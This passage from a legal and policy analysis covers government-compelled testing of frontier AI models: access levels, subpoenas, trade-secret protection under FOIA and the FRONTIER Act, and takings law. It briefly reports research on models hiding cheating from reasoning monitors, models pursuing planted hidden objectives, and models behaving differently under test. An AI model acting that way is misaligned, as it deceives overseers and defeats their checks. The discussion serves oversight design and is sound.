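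A drafter should therefore write the power as if the exception did not apply. The agency would issue its order as an administrative subpoena. The developer could object within, say, three working days, and an administrative law judge or a court would rule within a week. No fine would accrue before the ruling, but the statute could pause the testing deadline so that an objection did not use up the time for testing. Meanwhile, the developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and its logs, as the police may guard a hotel register. If the agency had reason to expect deletion, it could ask a judge for a warrant without notice. The majority in the hotel case cited a Justice Department count of about 335 federal administrative subpoena powers in 2002, so the procedure would be familiar to the government and large companies.

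Even the mine inspectors were subject to a similar check, because their statute barred forced entry and the Labor Department had to sue an owner who turned them away. The judge could then protect the owner's particular interests, and in one such case a court ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential. For an AI developer, the most useful order would often be one that allowed the test at a lower access level.

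### What each access level reveals

Evaluators can work at seven levels of access, each with its own value and risk. The Fourth Amendment does not specify which level a particular test needs.

| Access level | What an evaluator can learn | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | How the product treats ordinary users and whether its filters hold | Test questions and answers, but little about the model's design |
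| Queries with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Dangerous answers, and login details that would let someone obtain more |
| Fine-tuning | What a user could restore or add with further training | A version trained to do harm, if anyone can export it |
| Internal activations and reasoning | Whether the processing behind an answer matches the answer | Design details, and reasoning text that rivals could use for training |
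| Model weights | Most of the above, without depending on the developer's servers | The whole model, permanently |
| Training data and code | Where a behaviour came from, and whether test questions were in the training data | Methods that rivals could reuse, and licensed or personal data |
| Staff and records | What the company knew, tested and changed | Business plans, legal advice and employees' private information |

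The levels of access do not form a single scale of intrusiveness. An interview with an engineer exposes far less than a copy of the weights, but it may reveal something the weights cannot, such as whether the company ignored its own warning signs. Training code could be worth more than the weights to a rival with plenty of computing power, since the rival could use the methods in its next model. Theft of the weights is more dangerous to the public, because a thief can run them without filters and without knowing how the developer made them.

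Ordinary queries are easy to run and show what customers will get, so they are the right way to test filters. They measure dangerous knowledge poorly because the model's refusals hide it. Running the model without safeguards, which the developer can do on its own servers, fixes much of this problem. Even then, a low score can understate what the model can do if the evaluators used weak prompts or gave it poor tools.

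Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It matters most when a developer claims to have removed a dangerous ability. In research released in 2025, Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested several methods meant to erase hazardous knowledge from a small open model. They could undo the best of these methods with 16 or fewer fine-tuning steps, each a single update to the weights. Larger models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that an ability can look absent when tested with queries alone, even though it is merely hard to reach. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface without handing over the weights, so this finding does not justify government custody of the model.

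Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, and reasoning is the text that many models write before giving an answer. Evaluators look at both because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only its actions. When they trained the model not to write incriminating thoughts, it learned to cheat without revealing its intention. An evaluator who relies on the reasoning therefore needs to know whether the developer penalised the model during training for what it wrote there. A sworn answer and the relevant training records may be enough to establish this without access to the code.

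The best evidence for deeper access comes from an exercise that Anthropic researchers published in the same month. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are a small sample, and the researchers planted the objective themselves. The successful teams also had both kinds of access, so the exercise doesn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough. It supports access beyond queries when the agency suspects that a model is concealing something about its aims. It is much weaker evidence for such access in a chemistry test, where a model without safeguards has no instruction to hide the answer.

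These experiments support requiring each order to explain why less access would be insufficient. A statute that set one level of access for every model would either expose weights just to run a benchmark or leave evaluators unable to test a claim of removal. S. 2938 makes every level available at once except staff interviews, which its list of materials does not mention, while Warner's bill starts with access to the weights.

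### Seeing without taking

An evaluator can use deep access without keeping copies of what it sees. The simplest method is on-site review, in which evaluators work at the developer's offices, on its machines, and leave without files. This keeps the weights under the company's own security, which matters because government systems have suffered serious breaches. But it also lets the company's staff log the prompts, learn confidential questions and train the next model on them. If the questions are classified, using them in the developer's building may be unlawful. Evaluators also remember what they read, and a person who reviews one developer's code may later review a rival's.

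A secure computing environment can protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. Some modern processors can isolate a program and its data even from the owner of the machine, and they issue a signed statement proving which software ran. The developer loads encrypted weights, the evaluator loads encrypted questions, and only the agreed results leave. The statement does not prove that the weights were those of the release candidate, so the developer has to commit in advance to a digital fingerprint of the file, and someone has to compare it with the product later. The isolation can also have flaws, and the largest models run across many processors, which makes the arrangement harder to build and slower to approve. An agency should prepare the environment in advance, since a two-month release schedule leaves no time to design one.

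Another method is for the evaluator to write the test code and the developer to run it. The weights stay where they are, and the evaluator needs no account on the company's network. But the developer then controls the evidence. It could run the code on a safer version, repeat a test until it got the score it wanted, or change the settings so that the model performed badly. The evaluator can reduce these risks by requiring the fingerprint, watching the run, keeping complete logs and repeating a random sample of tests on equipment it controls. Knowingly giving the government false material facts is already a federal crime, which deters outright lies but does little to prevent a half-hearted effort.

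Bans on copying address the remaining risk that an evaluator keeps something it should not. The statute could forbid downloads, limit notes to what the report needs, and require both deletion by a fixed date and a log of everyone who had access. Such a ban can punish a careless official only after a leak, and it will not stop a foreign intelligence service. Technical limits on exporting files protect better than a promise to delete them, though a court can enforce the promise more easily. Outside evaluators need the same rules as government ones, plus limits on working for the company's rivals.

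Each of these methods leaves the developer in control of something the evaluator needs, so a company can obstruct testing without refusing access. It can cap the number of queries, take days to fix a login, supply an older version or insist on a lawyer at every session. It would be better for the statute to require working terms in the order than for the agency to respond by demanding the weights, which is the most dangerous form of access. The terms would include a minimum query rate, the tools that the company's own researchers use, a named engineer who must reply within a day, and a version of the model that does not change during testing. Time the developer spent in breach would not count toward the testing deadline. If the obstruction continued, the agency could ask the neutral decision-maker for the next access level, using its log of the delays as evidence.

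The developer also needs protection from the evaluator, because an agency can damage a release by repeatedly asking for another tool or another week. The order should cap the number of days at each level and require the agency to justify any extension with what it has found so far.

### The source code fight at the CFTC

In November 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed rules that would have given it routine access to valuable trading code. Under Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), firms that trade by algorithm would have had to keep their trading source code in a repository, among other duties. They would have had to open it to the CFTC and the Justice Department in the same way as ordinary business records, without a subpoena.

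The CFTC asked because a faulty algorithm can disturb a market within seconds, and investigators may need the exact version that was running at the time. A repository with a record of changes lets them retrieve it. Critics objected to giving the government power to read the code whenever an official asked, but few objected to keeping old versions.

Trading firms replied that source code was not an ordinary business record because it shows how a firm will trade, not just how it has traded. A rival that obtained the code could copy the strategy or trade against it. The firms doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe, and they pointed out that the agency could already subpoena it when it had a reason to investigate. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, took up the argument and said that removing the subpoena requirement would deprive the code's owners of due process.

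The CFTC softened its proposal in November 2016. The revised version would have let staff see source code only through a subpoena or a "special call", a formal demand that the commissioners had to authorise. This would have removed the risk of a junior official asking for code on a whim. Opponents still objected because the special call left the decision with the agency that wanted the code. The hotel case supports their objection, since a vote by the commissioners is a useful internal check but does not give the company a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty.

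In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew all of Regulation AT, including its testing and risk controls, and proposed broad principles under which exchanges would manage the risks of electronic trading. The source code clause contributed to the rule's failure by giving opponents an issue that was easy to explain. Firms had also opposed a new registration requirement and the cost of the controls, and the agency's leadership had changed after the 2016 election.

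A sponsor of an AI testing bill can learn from the CFTC, which asked for the broadest access first and offered safeguards when it was already losing the argument. The subpoena it tried to avoid would have been a small burden, since it expected to need the code only occasionally. A bill that first required a company to preserve its model and logs, and allowed deeper access only under an order the company could contest, would give investigators most of what they need and keep the dispute over weights from defeating the rest of the bill. If the sponsor still wants routine access to weights, that should be a separate clause, so that Congress can reject it without rejecting the tests.

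### Matching a suspected capability to an access level

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a new model for anyone to download, and says it has removed the model's knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen. The evaluating body has reason to doubt this, because an earlier model from the same company scored well on a confidential set of biology questions and the new one was trained on much of the same data. The body specifically suspects that, after modest further training, the model could help a novice with steps that the unmodified version does not explain.

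Ordinary queries would not test that suspicion. If the model refused or answered badly, the agency would learn only how the published version behaves before anyone changes it. Querying the model with its safeguards removed would be better, but the company claims to have erased the knowledge itself, and prompts cannot show whether a little training would bring it back. The agency can explain this in its order and cite the 2025 experiments on erased knowledge as evidence that prompts can miss knowledge that training would recover.

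Fine-tuning is therefore the least intrusive level of access that is sufficient. The agency sends a training set and a list of settings, and the developer runs the training on its own servers, in a separate account, while an evaluator watches. The agency then puts the confidential questions to three versions: the release candidate, the same model after fine-tuning, and an older public model that has had the same training. If the release candidate answers 20% correctly, the tuned version 60% and the older model 58%, the erasure has failed, but the new model adds little to what people can already download. If the older model instead scored 25%, the result would point to a new danger and justify a study with volunteers.

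The training set must not contain the answers to the test, or the agency would be measuring what it had just taught the model. The agency would also have to state in advance how much training it would do. A developer could fairly object to a month of expert effort on a large cluster if a real user would have a weekend and a rented machine. The agency might reply that a state-backed group would be willing to spend longer. The neutral decision-maker can settle this by checking which user the written finding describes.

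The weights should stay on the company's servers until it releases them, even if it plans to do so soon. If the test goes badly, the company may decide not to publish, and a copy held by the agency would then be the kind of leak the test was meant to prevent. The tuned version should stay on the company's servers until the company deletes it under observation. The agency keeps the scores, the logs and a fingerprint of the model.

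The answer would change if the company sold the model only through its own interface and offered no fine-tuning. Customers could not retrain the model, so querying it with the safeguards removed would normally be enough. The agency could still ask to fine-tune the model, arguing that someone might steal the weights, but the agency would need evidence about the company's security and should next request the security records rather than the model.

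## Keeping trade secrets confidential in government hands

Even if the weights never leave the developer's servers, the evaluating body ends a test with information that rivals would want. This might include scores, logs of the model's answers, a description of the filters and the developer's security records. An outsider could obtain it through a public-records request, another agency, Congress, a state government, a contractor, a lawsuit, a former employee or theft. Different laws apply to these routes, so a statute that only promised "confidentiality" would leave several of them open.

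### The Trade Secrets Act

The *Trade Secrets Act* (18 U.S.C. § 1905) applies to every federal evaluator, whatever an AI statute adds. It makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work" in a way "not authorized by law". Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and lose their jobs. According to the Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA*, a guide to lawsuits over the release of company records, a federal appeals court read the Act as covering "practically any commercial or financial data" that a federal employee collects, which would include the whole evaluation file.

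An AI statute could accidentally weaken this protection. The crime covers only disclosures that no law authorizes, so a clause letting the agency publish whatever results it considered appropriate would probably make a damaging publication lawful. The statute should list what the agency may publish and who may receive the rest.

Prosecutions are also rare. By August 2026, TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a research group that tracks federal prosecutions, listed two prosecutions under the section for the fiscal year. This may be because leaks are uncommon or because agencies seldom trace them. A company cannot sue under the Act, so it relies on prosecutors to enforce it.

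### Public-records requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), almost anyone, including a company's competitors, can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that was obtained from a person and is privileged or confidential.

The Supreme Court widened Exemption 4 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in food stamps. Lower courts had long asked whether release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that test, overturning more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Information now qualifies for the exemption at least when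 its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The Court left open whether information can lose its protection if the government gives no assurance of confidentiality, as Inside Government Contracts' *DOJ Issues New Guidance for Treatment of Confidential Information* (2019) points out. Congress can avoid the question by requiring every test order to include a written assurance.

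Exemption 4 leaves a gap for compelled evaluations because it covers only information "obtained from a person". Scores meet this requirement if the developer runs the test and submits them. If government staff run the test, the government has produced the scores itself, and courts generally do not treat such information as obtained from a person unless it reveals something the company supplied. Testing by government staff, the most independent form, therefore has the weakest protection under this exemption. Officials could classify results that bear on national security, but most results would not justify classification.

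Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act protects examination reports written by or for bank regulators from mandatory disclosure. The government's AI testing centre may have similar protection if its agreements with developers are cooperative research agreements under federal technology-transfer law. That law forbids disclosing a partner's trade secrets and lets a federal laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years. NIST described the 2024 agreements as memoranda of understanding and has not published their confidentiality terms. Even if those agreements qualify, the law applies to cooperative research, so it would not cover a test that the developer had opposed.

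A statute that compels testing therefore needs its own secrecy clause, which would operate through Exemption 3. That exemption covers records that another federal statute specifically shields from disclosure. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 3*, a statute enacted after 28 October 2009 qualifies only if it "specifically cites" the exemption, 5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(3). In 2015 a federal trial court in Washington rejected a 2014 information-security law as an Exemption 3 statute because the law lacked this citation.

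### Notice and the right to sue

Executive Order 12600, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1987, generally requires an agency to warn a company before releasing information that the company has marked as confidential. The company may object, and if the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why in writing and wait some time before releasing the information. But a later president could revoke the order, and it gives companies no enforceable right. A statute could adopt the same steps and fix the notice period at, say, ten working days.

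A company that loses its objection can ask a court to set aside the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, usually by arguing that the Trade Secrets Act makes the release unlawful. The Supreme Court settled the basis for such suits in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), after the carmaker tried to stop the release of its affirmative-action reports. The justices held that the FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, and that the Trade Secrets Act does not itself give companies a right to sue.

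The company has to justify the secrecy, and the court ordinarily considers only the record that the agency compiled before the lawsuit, as the Department of Justice explains. A developer must therefore include its evidence in its written objection. If it waits until it sues, it may be unable to add that evidence, just as the Vinyl Institute could not add its consultant's report.

Once a rival has a document, its release cannot be undone. The Toxic Substances Control Act generally bars the EPA from releasing information whose confidentiality is in dispute until a court has ruled. An AI statute should do the same, with an exception for imminent danger to the public.

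### What the FRONTIER Act protects

Section 5(r) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) exempts from FOIA disclosure the "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials" that reach the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security under section 5, the part of the bill on licensed outside evaluators. The exemption applies whether the evaluator or the developer wrote the document, which avoids the gap in FOIA's Exemption 4.

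But section 5(r) cites "section 552 of title 5" without "(b)(3)", the paragraph that contains Exemption 3. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about a similar omission in a clause in government spending laws that restricts the release of data tracing guns used in crimes. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Justice* (2021), journalists had asked for the number of guns traced back to police ownership. A divided Ninth Circuit panel held that the clause did not exempt the data because it never cited Exemption 3. The Second Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion about the clause in December 2020, according to the Department of Justice's summary of *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. ATF*. It reasoned that the later statute prevails even if it does not follow a citation rule that an earlier Congress wrote.

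Section 5(r) is in a better position than the gun clause, which did not mention FOIA. A judge could find that Congress's purpose is plain and that the missing "(b)(3)" is unimportant. But a strict reading of the citation rule would defeat section 5(r), and anyone suing under FOIA can choose to file in Washington, D.C., where the trial court rejected the 2014 law. The sponsors can remove the doubt by adding "(b)(3)".

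The larger gap is in section 4, which requires developers to send the government several kinds of sensitive material:

| Material sent under section 4 | Protection in the bill |
|---|---|
| Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | Access only for staff with a "specific need to know" |
| Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same need-to-know rule |
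| Unredacted copies of documents that the developer published with redactions | No specific rule |

The need-to-know rule in section 4(g)(3) restricts which officials may read the reports, but it does not exempt the reports from FOIA or cite Exemption 3. A developer would have to rely on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act. Those would probably protect most incident reports, since the developer wrote them and the bill provides a confidential reporting channel, which should count as an assurance of privacy. A clause exempting the reports by name would be more certain protection, which matters because an incident report might describe exactly how a thief reached the weights.

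The bill's oddest omission is protection for unredacted copies. A developer may redact a trade secret before publishing, but section 4(f) requires it to send the Under Secretary the full text. The need-to-know rule covers only reports submitted under section 4(g), and section 5(r) covers only section 5, so neither applies. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules for handling sensitive information, but as part of licensing evaluators. A single clause could cover everything the government receives under the Act, cite Exemption 3 in full and apply the need-to-know rule throughout.

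### Other agencies, Congress and the states

The Trade Secrets Act does not stop an agency from sharing trade secrets with other agencies when another law authorizes it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, officials who receive information from another agency face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as those who collected it. These penalties protect against leaks but do not limit how the receiving agency uses the information.

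Limits on sharing and use within the government matter because the government is also a customer and a law enforcer. An evaluator might pass a developer's cost data to an official negotiating a contract with that developer, or its internal emails to an antitrust investigator. Some sharing is desirable, since the chemistry test in the earlier example might need weapons experts from another department. A statute could allow sharing for evaluation and emergency response, require a written agreement and a log for each transfer, and require a separate legal basis for any other use. Section 5(n) of the FRONTIER Act instead gives the Attorney General access to the unredacted assessment report on request, with no limit on its use. The wording of section 5(r) would also not cover that copy, because it mentions only disclosure to the Under Secretary.

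Congress has stronger access than any agency. FOIA does not authorize withholding information from Congress, and the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution or lawsuits for legislative acts, such as reading a document into the committee record. Lawmakers are unlikely to give up this access or protection, and they need some access to check whether the evaluating body is doing its job, but they can accept practical limits. Committee staff could read the most sensitive pages at the agency without copying them, and the agency could notify the developer of a request so the developer could explain the risk to the committee. The FRONTIER Act's annual incident report to Congress is safer still because it must be anonymized and omit trade secrets.

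The FRONTIER Act's protection of trade secrets is weakest in the states. A state attorney general who opts in may receive incident and risk reports under section 4 and assessment reports under section 5. The bill is unclear on whether states get the full assessment reports, since one provision entitles them to "reports" and another requires the developer to send them a redacted copy. Section 5(r) exempts the documents from the federal public-records law, but not from the state laws that apply once a state office holds them. The Under Secretary may write rules on secure transmission, but those rules would not change a state's obligations when someone requests the documents.

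Chemical law offers a better model because it lets the EPA give a state confidential information for enforcing a law only if the state has agreed to protect it with comparable procedures and has the legal authority to do so. An AI bill could set the same condition. A state with a broad public-records law would then have to pass an exemption or accept redacted reports.

### Contractors, lawsuits and former staff

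The Trade Secrets Act covers federal officers and employees and a few special groups, such as private-sector staff on formal exchange with an agency, but not contractors in general. Prosecutors must first prove that the defendant "was an officer or employee of the United States", according to the Department of Justice's archived manual *Protection Of Government Property*. An engineer at an outside evaluator who described a developer's training method to a friend at a rival would therefore probably not violate the Act.

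Other laws fill part of the gap. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime for anyone, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue and, in some circumstances, obtain a seizure order before trial, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Those remedies work better against deliberate theft than careless disclosure. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose confidentiality terms that bind their evaluators and any subcontractors, but it has no criminal penalty for an evaluator who leaks. Bank law is stricter in one respect, since it makes it a crime for an examiner, "public or private", to disclose borrowers' names from an examination.

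Former employees present a similar problem. The Trade Secrets Act punishes someone who discloses information while "being" an officer or employee, and a defendant who had already resigned would argue that it does not cover him. Evaluators and AI developers recruit from the same small pool, so an evaluator who has seen one company's methods may well join another. Companies sometimes ask courts to bar a former employee from a new job on the theory that he would inevitably disclose their trade secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States*, federal courts disagree on whether the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows such orders.

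Congress can avoid both disputes by copying the chemical law, which punishes any individual who obtained protected information under its confidentiality section and knowingly and wilfully discloses it to someone not entitled to it. That wording covers contractors and people who have left the agency. The AI statute might also bar people who inspected a company's code or weights from joining a direct rival for a short period, perhaps six months. A longer ban would make recruitment harder for an agency that already struggles to compete on pay. Staff who had only run queries wouldn't need a ban.

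Lawsuits can also expose trade secrets. The agency might have to defend its finding in public, or a company in a private dispute might subpoena the agency's file on a rival. Judges can order the parties to keep documents confidential, and agencies usually have rules forbidding staff to answer outside subpoenas without permission. Before ordering disclosure in a federal trade-secret case, the court must also let the owner explain its interest in secrecy in a sealed filing, under a provision reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. An AI statute could extend that right to any case in which a party seeks evaluation records.

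Private plaintiffs could also use the evaluation to reach the developer's legal advice. Attorney-client privilege normally lets a company keep its lawyers' memo about an incident out of court, but most federal appeals courts hold that giving such a memo to one government agency waives the privilege against everyone else. Congress changed this for banks in 2006, so a bank that gives its supervisor a privileged document during the supervisory process can still withhold it from other parties. The FRONTIER Act gives outside evaluators and officials broad access to company records but has no such clause. Developers' lawyers would have good reason to advise their clients to write less down, which would deprive evaluators of some of the best evidence of what a company knew.

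### What drug, chemical and bank regulators keep secret

Regulators that routinely handle company secrets differ most in what they eventually make public.

| Regulator | What it keeps secret | What limits the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Manufacturing methods, and usually the application itself until approval | Publication of the agency's reviews after approval |
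| EPA, for chemicals | Information that meets the legal test for secrecy | Justification, agency checks, expiry, and little protection for health and safety data |
| Bank supervisors | Almost everything in an examination | Access for courts and Congress, and the regulator's own choice to publish |

The FDA's disclosure rules depend on timing. Before approval, the agency generally won't confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made it public. After approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA has 30 days to publish the documents behind its decision, with trade secrets removed. Doctors can then see why officials thought the drug worked, while the manufacturing process stays secret. Courts make a similar distinction under FOIA. According to the Department of Justice, the federal appeals court in Washington limits "trade secret" to a valuable plan, formula,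 process or device used in making a product. Training methods would probably qualify, and there is a good argument that model weights would too. A model's score on a chemistry test would not, though it could still be confidential commercial information.

Under the chemical law, a company must claim secrecy when it submits information and certify that it has taken reasonable steps to protect it, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not readily discover the information by analysing the product. It must also justify most claims in writing, although categories such as process details and customer lists are exempt. The EPA reviews most claims to a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others, normally within 90 days. Protection for claims that need justification lapses after ten years unless the company justifies it again. Claims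 made when the 2016 rewrite took effect reached that limit in June 2026.

Bank secrecy is the broadest of the three. Supervisors treat examination findings as their own property, and a bank may not publish its own rating. The usual justification is that news of a weakness could cause depositors to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. Most of that argument does not apply to AI developers, because they have no depositors. A different reason for secrecy is that publishing an unfixed weakness in a model's safeguards could help an attacker. That risk generally ends when the developer fixes the weakness, whereas a bank examination can stay secret indefinitely.

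### The breach at the bank regulator

Banks' information had strong legal protection when hackers broke into the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In February 2025 the OCC discovered that someone was using an administrative account to read staff mailboxes. It disclosed an incident that month and told Congress in April that it was a major one. The emails included highly sensitive information about the banks' condition. According to Bloomberg, the hackers had read about 150,000 emails from roughly 100 accounts, starting in 2023.

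The acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency blamed long-standing organizational weaknesses for the exposure. No disclosure exemption had failed and no official had leaked the records, which would have been almost impossible to obtain through a public-records request. The agency was already subject to the general federal information-security law, so an AI statute that only required the evaluating body to follow that law would offer little reassurance.

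JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the largest banks, responded by cutting back the information they sent the OCC electronically, Bloomberg reported. They did so even though banks must by law cooperate with their examiners and face them every year. AI developers would probably do the same, and an evaluating body with a two-month testing window would not have time for a dispute over file transfers. The statute could let developers insist on inspection at their own offices until an independent reviewer had approved the agency's systems. It should also require the agency to tell affected companies about a breach within, say, 72 hours, the deadline the FRONTIER Act sets for most developers' incident reports.

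The emails had piled up because staff discussed confidential work on an ordinary office system. An evaluating body should keep evaluation files off email and delete logs once the deadline for challenging a finding has passed. Deleting the logs would make old results harder to check, so the agency could keep the scores, the method and the model's digital fingerprint, which take up little space and reveal less than the logs.

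Model weights need stronger security than other trade secrets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five security levels. The fourth should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and the fifth should stop their highest-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues judged that companies could not then reach the fifth level without help from the national security community. An agency holding several developers' weights would be a more attractive target than any single developer, so the fourth level looks like the minimum for government custody. NIST has not published the security rules its centre applies to models, so outsiders cannot tell how close it comes to that level.

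Model weights, unlike emails, are large enough that an agency can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its system. At 100 kilobytes per second, one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days to copy out, while scores and short answers could still pass. But the limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, and a thief who could compress the weights would need less time, so the agency would also need physical controls and alarms for unusual traffic. Keeping the weights with the developer avoids most of this work, but the agency would still have to protect the rest of the file.

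### NetChoice's objection

The tech industry group NetChoice raised concerns about trade secrets as soon as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act appeared in June 2026. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk. NetChoice generally supported the effort but wanted changes to the bill. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI replied that he thought it riskier not to rely on outside verifiers. He may be right, but his reply does not address whether the trade secrets would be safe.

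Hedger's word "entrepreneurs" is too broad for the companies at risk, since the audits applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies have lawyers and security teams, and they already show sensitive material to auditors, cloud providers and government testers under contract. Hedger also did not specify in his statement how a secret would leak.

The FRONTIER Act, a later bill from the same two sponsors, shows that he had a point. Federal staff who leaked would face prosecution, and Exemption 4 would probably defeat most requests from rivals. But the bill has no criminal penalty for evaluators who leak, no condition on the states and no specific protection for the unredacted copies. A few added clauses would fix these defects, so they are a poor reason to give up the audits. Legislation can do less about the risk of theft, which is a reason to send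 the government less material.

### When secrecy hides a hazard

Secrecy clauses tend to multiply because each one looks reasonable on its own. Congress adopted the citation rule after the number of such clauses caused "widespread concern" that agencies would withhold information people needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010). Cramer's *An End to Topictivity* (March 2026) criticizes laws that let agencies withhold records because of their topic, whatever their value to citizens and journalists. Section 5(r) is open to that criticism because it would exempt a whole assessment report, including any finding that the developer had ignored its own safety rules. The bill does separately require the developer to publish a redacted version.

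Companies also claim more secrecy than they need when doing so has no downside. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that about 95% of companies' notices of new chemicals contained some information marked confidential. Much of it may have been sensitive, but the EPA rarely had the staff to challenge a claim, so neither the agency nor the public could tell how much. *Argus Leader* makes the problem worse for ordinary FOIA requests, because a company no longer has to show that disclosure would hurt it.

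An unchecked confidentiality rule can hide a bank's problems from the public. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors and investors learned this only because the Federal Reserve chose to publish its review afterwards. Publishing the warnings earlier might have caused the run sooner, but it might also have pushed the bank's managers to fix the problems while they were small.

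An AI statute can limit over-claiming by setting different rules for different kinds of information. Weights, training code and unpublished methods should stay protected for as long as the developer keeps them secret, because a fixed time limit could force the release of something dangerous. Claims over test results and descriptions of safeguards should lapse after two or three years unless the developer renews them with reasons, because ten years is too long for a model that customers may stop using within two. The developer should not be able to claim trade secrecy over the fact that a test found a dangerous capability or that an incident occurred. The agency could delay releasing that fact while the developer fixed the weakness, but it should have to set a release date.

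The evaluating agency must also check confidentiality claims. Only a few companies build frontier models, so it could review every claim that covers a safety finding, whereas the EPA can only sample. A senior executive should sign each claim, just as the chemical law requires companies to certify theirs. The agency should be able to reject a claim if it gives the developer the same notice and right to sue that apply to a FOIA release. Information should stay secret until the agency has reviewed the claim, because a late decision can be corrected but a mistaken release cannot.

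## When forced disclosure requires compensation

Confidentiality rules limit who learns a developer's secrets, but the evaluating body will sometimes lawfully disclose or use those secrets. The government may then have to pay for the developer's loss under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment. The clause covers only acts that the law authorizes, so a developer would probably have no takings claim if an official illegally leaked its training method.

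### Monsanto's pesticide data

Companies must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and they must support the application with research. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data in its applications. It kept the data secret because rivals could use it to register similar products. In 1978 Congress let the EPA use one company's data to judge another's application and publish most of the safety data. Monsanto sued, and the trial court barred the EPA from applying either provision.

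The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the trial court's order in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, first concluded that the data could be property. The Constitution does not create property rights, so the Court looked to Missouri law, which protected trade secrets. It added that owners can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, much as they can with land.

The harder question was whether the government had taken that property. Courts generally weigh three factors under the 1978 *Penn Central* test: the character of the government's action, its economic effect on the owner, and how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment. The Court decided *Monsanto* on expectations alone. Because Congress had rewritten the pesticide law twice, the result depended on when Monsanto had submitted each study.

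| Date of submission | Rules at that time | Taking if the EPA later uses or publishes the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule in the pesticide law on use or disclosure of safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | No publication of data marked and accepted as trade secrets, and no use for a rival without consent | Possibly |
| After 30 September 1978 | Use for rivals and publication allowed on stated terms | No |

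For its earliest data, Monsanto could rely only on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court held that the Act's criminal penalty for unauthorized disclosure was not a promise of secrecy, because Congress might authorize disclosure later, and a company in an industry of "great public concern" should have expected that possibility. The Act also did not bar the EPA from using the data internally.

Justice O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the period before 1972. She saw no reason why a clause in the pesticide law should create a firmer expectation of confidentiality than a general criminal statute with heavier penalties. She had a good point, but the majority's view is the law. Developers who handed over weights under S. 2938, a Senate bill with no confidentiality clause, would be in roughly the position Monsanto was in before 1972.

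From 1972 to 1978, federal law explicitly guaranteed that if a company marked a study as a trade secret when submitting it, and the EPA agreed, the agency would neither publish the study nor use it to approve a rival's product without the company's consent. Using such a study under the looser 1978 rules would break that guarantee. The EPA argued that federal law had displaced Missouri's property law, but the Court rejected this argument because the Takings Clause would have no force if Congress could do that. Even so, Monsanto would have a claim only if it had marked the data, the data were secrets under Missouri law, and any payment from rivals fell short of its loss.

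After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms and could either submit its data and sell the pesticide in the United States, or keep the data and sell only abroad. The Court said that a "voluntary submission" in return for registration could hardly be a taking if the company knew the conditions and they served a legitimate government interest. Monsanto argued that Congress could not make it give up property to obtain a benefit. The Court answered that Congress already had the power to restrict pesticide sales, and noted that Monsanto had kept investing and submitting data after the change.

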